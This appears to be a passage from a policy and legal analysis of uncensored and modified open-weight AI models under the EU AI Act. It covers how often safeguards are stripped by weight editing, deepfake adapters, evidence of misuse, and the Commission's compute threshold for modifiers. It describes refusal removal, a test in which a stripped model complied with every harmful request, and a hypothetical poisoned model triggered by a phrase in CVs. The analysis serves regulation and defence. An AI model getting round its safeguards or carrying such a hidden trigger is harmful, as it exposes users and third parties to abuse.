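The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face made by editing weights directly, a common method, rose from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report carried by a local station. Later counts that include other labels for uncensored models are only slightly higher. The security company ThreatDown found 6,644 in 2026, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July.

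10a Labs searched more widely, adding Chinese and Japanese terms and checking every release from 15 prolific publishers. It found 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 8,164 were repackaged copies of existing uncensored models, and 3,471 were originals, made by removing a model's safeguards. The rest were merges and training datasets.

These totals cannot be combined into a single growth curve because the studies defined and found models differently. Lin and colleagues counted more models in July 2025 than Sokhansanj did two months later. The best evidence of growth is 10a Labs' monthly series, which uses one method throughout. Publishers released about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a free tool that automated work that had required expert knowledge. NPR reports that the work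 can now take a few minutes, and an AI security executive told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

The rise may be somewhat smaller than it looks. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgement. If people who use the new tool label their models more consistently, a keyword search will also find a larger share of them. However, better labelling is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold increase.

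At least 1,055 accounts published originals, as Company B did in the earlier example, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Repackaging, the role of Company C, is much more concentrated. Three accounts are responsible for 52 per cent of the repackaged copies, which are the versions that run easily at home. Fewer than a quarter of the accounts that published originals also repackage models.

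The average original has 2.4 repackaged copies, so 10a Labs argues that deleting the original does little to make the model unavailable. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting platforms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes removal by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Both can be right, since a determined person will look for a copy elsewhere and a casual one may give up.

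### Deepfake variants of image models

People who modify image models often add an ability instead of removing a refusal. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied variants that make an image generator produce recognisable pictures of a particular person. On Civitai, a hub popular with makers of image models, publishers had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" by the end of 2024. Four in five of these were LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the "Celebrity" models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

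The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Just over 2,000 of them, or nearly 14 per cent, were designed to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those targeted women. Civitai hosted about nine in ten. Not all the subjects were famous, and one whose likeness carried the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. None of the model cards the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

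Making such an adapter takes little effort. Some publishers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded just one.

Civitai users can tip publishers in the site's own currency. Tips for all the celebrity models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. This is a rare measurement of what unaffiliated publishers earn, which matters for the AI Act's test of commercial activity. Tips this small do not suggest a business, although the figure excludes private commissions and payments made elsewhere.

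The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer a model's purpose from its description, which makes sexual use hard to measure. Publishers tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave publishers a reason to avoid explicit labels. The study covers only public models, and people who make deepfakes of someone they know have little reason to publish the adapter.

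### Evidence of use and harm

Neither the developer nor the hub sees what people ask a downloaded model, so researchers can only study use that leaves a trace elsewhere, such as in published software, websites or forum posts.

The most direct evidence comes from image tools. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied popular Spaces, which are small web applications that Hugging Face hosts so that visitors can use a model without downloading it, and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those, or about 61 per cent of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The report also found that 95 per cent targeted women and 6.7 per cent targeted a minor. Only 3 per cent of the audited Spaces showed any sign of moderation. People who use hosted image tools may differ from those who download adapters, but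 these are real requests, and many name or show a victim.

Lin and colleagues traced 52 web services to uncensored open language models by examining settings pages, network traffic and users' discussions. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some services fell into more than one category. One role-play service had more than 14,000 users and charged from $19.99 a month, and journalists had found prompts describing child sexual abuse on it. Twenty-five of the 52 services used models whose licences prohibited commercial use. A search of three underground forums found 32 listings involving uncensored models, some advertising services and others explaining how to build one.

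Two studies of software on the code-sharing site GitHub give different figures for how much of it is malicious. Lin and colleagues judged 14 of 229 applications (6 per cent) malicious after review by two security professionals. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It used a broader search and an automated classifier, and counted a wider range of hacking tools. Lin and colleagues treat all erotic role-play as malicious, although much of it is presumably lawful fiction for adults. By their count, publishers described 3,446 models as suitable for such role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, so sexual content appears to be a much more common purpose than hacking.

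Warnings about attackers grew more prominent in 2026. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, showed members of Congress in April how uncensored models can produce guidance for attacks, and gave lawmakers another demonstration in September. Stokel-Walker quotes the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, warning that anyone can now get nearly the best AI capabilities without guardrails.

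Some technical evidence supports that warning. Stokel-Walker reports a September test in which the AI company Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safety restrictions. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others can easily check a result like this because anyone can download the model.

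Documented attacks are harder to find. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower, and a cybercrime forum user who advised someone planning scam calls to use a tool that removes safeguards. NPR does not report that an attack followed in either case, and the chat room claim may be false. It also notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence, so even a proven case would not show that the attack depended on an uncensored model.

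Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Security researchers need to write attack code to test their own systems, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Other users complain that mainstream chatbots turn down harmless questions. The Taiwanese news article *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that around the start of September 2026, a start-up began selling security testers a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. This version still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Z.ai had released the original model the month before. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

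That argument is reasonable for language models, because security testers and criminals can use the same variant and nobody has shown how much extra crime results. It does not work for most deepfake adapters. An adapter that reproduces a particular woman's face without her consent has an identifiable victim and far fewer lawful uses.

### A cheap change can make the documentation wrong

The uncensored variants show that the computation used to change a model is a poor measure of the change's importance. Sokhansanj cites earlier research in which an hour of work on a consumer graphics card made a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. A card that performs 5 × 10^13 operations a second would perform about 1.8 × 10^17 in that hour. Training Company A's model took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, or 15 million times as many. Even if Company B needed a thousand such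 hours, it would use far less than the one-third of the original training computation in the Commission's indicative test for modifiers.

Most of A's documentation is still accurate after B's change, including its description of the architecture, the training data and the computing power used to train the base model. But its account of how the model responds to dangerous requests is false for B's version, and a downstream company would rely on that account to judge whether the model is safe. A cannot correct it, because it is still true of A's own model.

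*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing an open-weight model's worst-case risks by studying what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. A could do this before release, and could also try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove. The assessment would show E what a hostile modifier might achieve with A's model, but E would still have to find out what B did.

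## When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider under EU law

Under the European Commission's current reading of the AI Act, Company B is almost certainly not the provider of the uncensored variant it made from Company A's model. The same goes for Company C, which quantised B's variant, and Company D, which merged C's copy with another model. The Commission asks whether a modification changed the model significantly, and it judges this mainly by how much computing power the modifier used. Nearly every derivative on a model hub was made with far less computing power than the Commission's threshold.

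### A rule the Act left out

The Act defines a provider but has no rule on when a modifier becomes one. Two recitals in its preamble partly address the question. Under Recital 97, people can modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the recital doesn't specify when that happens. Under Recital 109, a modifier's duties as a provider should cover only the modification, and the modifier could meet them by adding information about the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

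In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission decided that some modifications are too minor to make anyone a provider, in line with the Blue Guide's rule on important changes to products. A modifier becomes the provider only after "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", where generality is roughly the range of tasks a model can do. Recital 109 mentions no minimum size for a modification, so on its own it could support a scheme in which everyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model commercially has a small duty to describe what they did.

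The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modifier used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model.

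The test applies only to people who are independent of the original developer. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface and never holds the weights, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor, and someone who downloads an open-weight model and changes it has that control.

The July 2025 text appears to be the version still in force. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates for the guidelines that would suggest a revision, 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 threshold and mentions no new test for modifiers. Its July date looks like a slip, since the official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025.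 An undated FAQ on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the same one-third test and the same two substitutes. The Commission promises there to review the guidelines regularly.

### Putting numbers into the test

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Tokens count twice if the developer trains on the same text twice. The 6 is approximate. Running a model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

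Suppose Company A's model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the earlier rough estimate of 2.7 × 10^24. A third of this new figure is 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes the model on 40,000 discharge letters of 750 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6), or about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP. The hospital group would have to use about 167,000 times as much computation to reach the threshold.

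The number of parameters appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out. For ordinary further training, a modifier therefore meets the test only if it trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For A's model, that means more than 5 trillion tokens, or about 6.7 billion discharge letters.

Other kinds of modification need even less. The table uses assumed figures for each.

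| Change to A's model | Assumption | Operations | How many times too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 30 million tokens | 4.9 × 10^18 | 167,000 |
| Direct weight edit | 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens, run forward to find which weights to change | 5.4 × 10^15 | 150 million |
| Merge by weighted average | three operations per weight | 8.1 × 10^10 | 10 trillion |

The Commission also lets developers estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. In one example it assumes a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the hospital's fine-tune would take one chip less than three hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 455,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the fine-tune would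 cost about $5 and reaching the threshold about $910,000.

If A had kept its training data secret and nobody could estimate its compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. That is about 24 times lower than the real one, so a developer's secrecy makes it easier for its modifiers to become providers. The difference would rarely matter. The hospital's fine-tune, for example, would still be nearly 7,000 times too small to make the hospital a provider.

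### What a modifier who crosses the line must do

A modifier who did become a provider would have lighter duties than a company that trained a model from scratch. Following Recital 109, the European Commission limits the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies to the modification, and the copyright policy and the public training summary to the data used in it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The open-source exemption can reduce these duties further, as it does for other providers.

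A modifier of a systemic-risk model gets no such relief. If the modification exceeds the threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model also matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. The modifier then has all the duties of a provider of a systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, state its compute to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. It can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

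Providers in either tier face a maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, which would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

So far, the authorities have directed enforcement at providers they can contact. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office had until then relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify. Both methods are of little use when the provider is a pseudonymous account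 on a model hub.

### The original developer's later versions

The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. It treats anything the developer does to the model afterwards, or has someone do on its behalf, as part of the same model. This would include fine-tuning it with twice the original computation, quantising it or releasing a version without refusals. The developer would have to keep its documentation up to date after such changes. An independent company that modified the model using 34 per cent of the original computation would probably have made a new model.

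The Commission did not make it explicit until its final guidelines that the line applies only to downstream companies, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. In its Service Desk answers, the Commission explains that developers constantly make small changes to released models and sometimes sell a heavily retrained one under a new name. It found no good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes, so for legal certainty it counts every version from the same developer and the same pre-training run as one model.

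The rule also affects when a developer must comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so a version released today may also have that long if it descends from an older pre-training run. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details.

It also seems to let the threshold for modifiers change over time. If A used another 1.2 × 10^24 operations on its model after release, the total would reach about 3.6 × 10^24, and a modifier's threshold would presumably rise to about 1.2 × 10^24. A modifier would need to know how much of A's later computation went into the version it downloaded.

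### Why the Commission chose computation

The European Commission says it wanted conditions that are simple to check because many people have to work out whether they are providers. It uses training compute, which combines the size of a model and the quantity of training data in a single number that a developer can estimate, with a permitted error of 30 per cent. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small organisations could use.

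The threshold is relative so that it treats large and small models equally. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times as much computation to train on the same amount of text. Under a fixed threshold, someone could become a provider by modestly fine-tuning a very large model, but not by extensively reworking a small one.

Proportionality is the other main reason. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* on the guidelines that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive burden. People add around 200 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone to Hugging Face each day, so a rule that made every uploader a provider would produce far more providers than the AI Office could supervise.

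The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking because it expects modifiers to use more computation in future, and says it may change its approach as the technology and the market develop.

These reasons are convincing for the duties about training data. Compute is a fair guide to the amount of data, and a modifier who trained on 30 million tokens has little to summarise and few copyright questions to answer. The reasons are less convincing for the documentation meant to tell downstream companies how a model behaves, since B needed very little computation to make A's account of the model's refusals false. The Commission bases the link between one third of the compute and a significant change on an "expectation" and cites no measurements for it.

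### Who answers for smaller changes

A modifier below the threshold has no duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission points out that the rules for AI systems cover importers, distributors and companies that use a system as well as its provider, but the rules for models cover only the provider. B therefore does not have to state that it removed the refusals.

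Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a downstream modification that does not create a new model. The firm infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. It adds that the Act does not require modifiers to give the original provider information, so the provider would have to obtain it by contract.

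That inference is doubtful for open-weight models. The Commission's rule that later versions belong to the same model covers only work by the original developer or on its behalf, and the guidelines say that different considerations apply when someone else makes the change. It would also be odd to require A to document changes it has no way of learning about. More likely, nobody has to document B's change.

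Orrick also suggests an exception based on the Blue Guide, under which a modifier who markets the model under its own name or trademark would become the provider. On a model hub, this exception would make most commercial uploaders providers, so the one-third test would rarely matter. The exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant. A court could still prefer it, since the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice and the Act's definition of a provider refers to names and trademarks.

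### Do uncensored variants change the "systemic risk"?

The one-third figure is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the European Commission says it will always need to look at individual cases. It could therefore decide that an uncensored variant meets the test even though the modifier used almost no computation.

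This argument fails for B because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A's model is well below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes such capabilities, and removing refusals does not add any. So neither A's model nor B's variant carries systemic risk in the legal sense, even if B's variant will help a user write a phishing script.

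The argument that removing safeguards makes someone a provider is stronger if the base model is classified as posing systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security, and a variant that complies with most requests its base model refused makes such harm more likely. But the Commission says in its guidelines that a developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the model still poses the risk. On that reasoning, removing the safeguards does not change the model's systemic risk.

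The first reading seems more sensible. Whether a model belongs in the top tier is a separate question from how much risk it poses once there, and a duty to reduce systemic risk would be pointless if safeguards could not reduce it. But a publisher accused of failing to meet a provider's duties could cite the European Commission's FAQ, which says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Commission would be in an awkward position if it fined someone who had relied on that sentence.

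The Commission's reasoning about foresight also favours the modifier. The Commission transfers the top-tier duties to someone who makes a very large modification because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. But a developer can easily foresee that people will remove a model's refusals, since thousands have already done this to other models. By this logic, the original developer's risk assessment should cover it.

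Even if the Commission treated B as a provider, B would have very little to do. A direct weight edit uses hardly any training data, so the training summary would be nearly empty and the copyright policy would have almost nothing to cover. If B released the model under a free and open-source licence, it would be exempt from documenting the modification as long as it published basic information about the model's capabilities and limitations. That information may be the most useful thing the Act could require of B. Classifying more modifiers as providers would therefore achieve little outside the top tier unless lawmakers also changed providers' duties.

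### Ten modifiers who each add a tenth

A model can change a great deal in small steps. Suppose ten companies modify A's model one after another, each using 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or 10 per cent of the original compute. The tenth version has had twice as much training compute as A's model, though no company has used close to a third of the original compute.

It makes no difference which model counts as the "original". Each company's share is 10 per cent if it compares its work with A's model. If it uses the version it downloaded instead, the share falls from 10 per cent for the first company to about 5 per cent for the last, because each company starts from a model that has had more training than the one before.

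The Commission could instead add up all the modifications since A's release. The fourth company would then push the total past one third, though it did no more than each of the three before it and may not know what they did. Because a modifier's duties cover only its own modification, the fourth company would document only its own tenth, and the first three would still have no duties.

Orrick discusses the simpler case of one company that modifies a model several times. The guidelines do not say whether to add the modifications together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and counts compute cumulatively when it applies the 10^25 threshold. This is sound advice for a company with records, but it does not help when unrelated developers each modify a model in turn.

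The chain of ten is unlikely for now because each step would take about 136,000 chip-hours on the Commission's assumptions, which few uploaders could afford. About a fifth of the recorded fine-tunes on Hugging Face are two or more steps from the first model in their chain, but ten hospital-sized fine-tunes in a row would together use only about 1/17,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Chains like the one from B to D matter because small changes in behaviour accumulate, and a compute total wouldn't measure that.

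Cumulative counting causes more trouble near the 10^25 threshold. If an original model took 8 × 10^24 operations and three companies in turn each added 10 per cent of that amount, the third company's version would total 1.04 × 10^25. The Act might then presume that this version carries systemic risk, although none of the three companies used a third of the original compute. The Commission could reasonably hold that moving a model over the threshold significantly changes its systemic risk, and treat the third company as the provider. To predict this, that company would have to know the compute used in every earlier step.

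Merging can have the same effect with almost no additional compute. When someone combines the weights of several models, the European Commission includes the compute used to train all of them in the merged model's cumulative total. If each of D's two parents took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merge would have 1.2 × 10^25 and fall in the top tier. But averaging weights normally works only on models that share a pre-training run, so most of that total would be the same computation counted twice. If the shared run were counted once, the total would be a little over 6 × 10^24. The Commission gives no rule for shared ancestry, so D's legal position could depend on how the compute is counted.

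### When the original developer excludes the EU

A developer might want to avoid the AI Act altogether by stating in its licence that nobody may use the model in the EU. Normally, if a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a system sold in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market and the original developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' systems, the Commission treats the company that brings the system to the EU as the model's provider.

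Company E, which sells the job-screening tool, could in this way become the provider of a general-purpose model without changing its weights. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but E has not modified anything, so it would apparently need to document the whole model, including a summary of A's training data, which E has never seen. The open-source exemption would probably not help, because the Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if, apart from narrow safety terms, it restricts who may use the model. E would also be using the model in breach of A's licence.

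A's exclusion may not reach E. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of the parent–child links that Laufer and colleagues examined on Hugging Face, so B might publish its variant under the MIT licence without repeating the exclusion. E could then become the provider because of an exclusion that does not appear on the page it downloaded from.

The Commission wrote this rule for companies that build systems and did not address what happens if B offers its variant of an excluded model to people in the EU. B would be the first to supply it there, which resembles placing it on the market, but B developed almost none of it. It is also unclear whether a sentence in a licence is "clear and unequivocal" enough if the hub still lets anyone in the EU download the files. A strict authority could ask the developer to block downloads from the EU as well, because otherwise one sentence would let the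 developer pass its duties to a company that lacks the information to fulfil them.

### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission could instead have asked how much a modification has changed a model's behaviour, as *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) proposes. This is one of the reports that came out of work by 15 outside experts, whom the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited between September 2024 and June 2025 to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. The experts also contributed to the consultation on the guidelines.

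The direct method is to test the original and the modified model and compare either their capability profiles, which show how well each model does in different areas, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal differences that don't show up in the profiles. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly have the same score, but they may have as few as 40 correct answers in common.

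The method that needs fewer resources is to predict the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning technique, the amount of computation and the data used. The Commission's one-third test is a simple rule of this type. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend experiments to check how well such measures predict changes in behaviour.

They do not propose a threshold for either method. They think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so choosing the point is a matter of policy and law. They considered borrowing the Act's concept of substantial modification, which applies to AI systems, but it depends partly on a system's intended purpose, and general-purpose models have none. They also considered letting a developer assess in advance the effects of a certain amount of fine-tuning, but they know of no technique that could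 guarantee the result and doubt that one will appear soon.

Whether a behavioural test would detect B's change depends on what it measures. Suppose an evaluator asks 10,000 questions, of which 100 are requests that A trained its model to refuse. If B's edit changes 60 of those answers and nothing else, B's model still agrees with A's on 99.4 per cent of the test. If C's rounding changes 1 per cent of the other 9,900 answers, that is 99 changes, so C would appear to have modified the model more than B did. An evaluator would need to score refusals separately, and someone would have to decide in advance that refusals matter enough to do so.

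If each answer to those 10,000 questions involved 500 tokens, the test would take about 2.7 × 10^17 operations on A's model, or about nine minutes on the chip in the Commission's example. Two such chips could test 200 derivatives of this size a day. The main work would be writing good tests, keeping them secret so that publishers could not train their models to pass, updating them, and settling disputes over the results. A student who uploads a merge could not reasonably be expected to run a secret test first, so an authority or a hub would have to run it afterwards.

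A modifier also could not know in advance whether a purely behavioural rule would make it a provider, but it can calculate its position under the compute test before it starts. A more limited combination might work, with the Commission keeping the one-third compute threshold for most models and adding a standard refusal test for variants of systemic-risk models. There are few such base models, their variants could do the most damage, and the duties that follow from being a provider are substantial.

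### Deciding what counts as the model

Any test for modified models also depends on which changes count as changes to the model. Sun and colleagues propose a definition that limits the model to its trained parameters and architecture. Under that definition, B modified the model because it edited the weights. If B had instead built a chatbot that instructed A's model to ignore its safety training, B would have changed only a system.

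The proposal would be easy to apply, because an authority could compare the two sets of weights and see whether they differ. But it would not replace the one-third test, because it sets no threshold for how large a difference makes a new model. It would also treat some cases differently even though they look the same to a user. Suppose A published its model with a separate program that blocks dangerous requests. Under the proposal, someone who deleted that program would not have modified the model, but the result could be as permissive as B's variant.

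Sun and colleagues describe a similar difficulty that Italian regulators faced. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. These disclosures did not change the model, so the personal data may have remained embedded in it.

Adapters are difficult to classify under either approach. Training an adapter takes nearly as much computation as fine-tuning the whole model on the same text, so the one-third test treats the two almost alike. But an adapter does nothing without its base model, so it is doubtful whether it is a general-purpose AI model in its own right. If it is not, its publisher has not placed such a model on the market. On Hugging Face, adapters make up over half of the derivatives of models from the organisations whose models are modified most.

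## Where conformity assessment applies and where it does not

The one-third test does not affect Company E, because E's duties come from the job-screening tool it sells, not from the model inside it. E is the tool's provider even though it trained nothing and changed no weights.

### What E must show, and who checks

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, E must complete a conformity assessment against these requirements before it sells the tool. It must also sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool. It needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reports, and must keep its documentation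 available to the authorities for ten years.

E carries out the assessment itself. Article 43 prescribes an internal check by the provider for recruitment tools and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list. Outside certifiers, known as notified bodies, mainly assess products that already need third-party testing, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. National market surveillance authorities can demand E's documents and logs, but they are not required to examine the tool before it goes on sale. The assessment is therefore limited by what E knows about the tool, and E knows little about the model inside it.

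E has some time to find out more. The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared by then, on quality management. E can therefore follow a standard for organising its procedures, but has none yet for judging its data or the tool's accuracy.

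### What E needs to know about the model

The tool runs on D's merge of two models. One is C's quantised copy of B's uncensored variant of A's model, and E knows nothing about the other. Suppose B, C and D are accounts with no real names attached. E can message them through the hub, but they don't have to reply.

| What E needs to know | Who could know | What E can get |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which file the tool runs on | E | The file, which E should store in case D deletes it |
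| Which models it descends from | B, C and D | Tags, if the uploaders filled them in, or a comparison of weights with suspected parents |
| What the original training data contained | A and the developer of the second parent | A public summary, if the developer has published one |
| What B changed, and how | B | A model card, if B wrote one |
| How much quality C's rounding and D's merging cost | C and D | E's own tests, if the earlier versions are still online |
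| How the tool treats applicants from different groups | Nobody yet | E's own tests |
| Whether anyone planted hidden behaviour in the weights | Whoever did it | No reliable answer |

E can investigate on its own how the tool treats applicants. Suppose it runs 2,000 comparable CVs through the tool, half with names typical of one ethnic group and half with names typical of another. The tool shortlists 30 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so E has reason to worry. Detecting a gap of one percentage point as clearly would take about sixteen times as many CVs, or 16,000 in each group, which is manageable with software.

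Testing is less useful against deliberate tampering. The Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against "model poisoning", in which an attacker manipulates a pre-trained component. An uploader could train a model to favour any CV that contains a particular phrase, and E would be unlikely to detect this without knowing the phrase.

The Act does not settle whether E must ensure that the data A used to train the model are representative. Article 10 requires representative data for high-risk systems, but the rule covers only the testing data if the system's development does not involve training a model. E could argue that it trained no model, so only its testing data must be representative. The opposing argument is that lawmakers probably meant this exception for software that does not learn from data, and that otherwise any company could avoid the rules on training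 data by downloading a model. But if the rules do cover everything A used, almost no company could lawfully build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, because developers rarely disclose their data in enough detail to show that they are representative.

E's easiest solution may be to drop the merge and build on A's model directly. Its summaries would be somewhat worse, but it would no longer need any information from B, C or D. Conformity assessment probably affects model hubs mostly indirectly, by giving companies that build high-risk systems a reason to choose models from developers they can identify.

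### What suppliers owe E

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The original Act covered third parties that supply AI systems, tools, services, components or processes, and the 2026 amendment added AI models.

People who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. A therefore cannot rely on an open licence to avoid making an agreement with a company that builds a high-risk system on its model.

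D is not the provider of a general-purpose model, because merging uses far too little computation. But the merged model can still do a wide range of tasks, so it is probably a general-purpose model, and the exemption depends on what someone supplies, not on whether they are its provider. Oddly, on a literal reading, D has no obligations under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models but must sign an agreement with E. Someone who publishes an adapter under an open licence is in a better position, because an adapter is arguably only a component.

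This duty probably does not work on a hub. "Supplies" suggests a relationship between two businesses, and D may not know that E exists. A did not supply E directly, because E downloaded its file from D. Even if a court decided that an upload is a supply, E could not make a useful contract with someone known only by an account name. The Act lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would save drafting time but would not identify D.

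### How Article 25 passes the role to someone else

Once E's tool is on the market, another company can become its provider in two ways. A staffing agency that sells the tool under its own name becomes the provider, although the agency and E can divide the duties differently by contract. A customer that substantially modifies the tool also becomes the provider if the modified tool is still high-risk.

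Under a third rule, if a company gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that was not previously high-risk, such as a general chatbot, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

In all three cases, the earlier provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. Under the amended Article 25, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An earlier provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

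None of this applies to B, C or D, because they modified models and Article 25 covers changes to AI systems already on the market. There was no AI system until E built one. E also has no right to A's help under this rule, because A published a model, not a system.

The line between an ordinary update and a substantial modification is hard to draw. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, works through the example of a retailer that buys an assessed tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate the changes. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that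 includes the paper, but CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify:

- using the tool for every job the retailer advertises
- retraining it regularly on the last twelve months of applications
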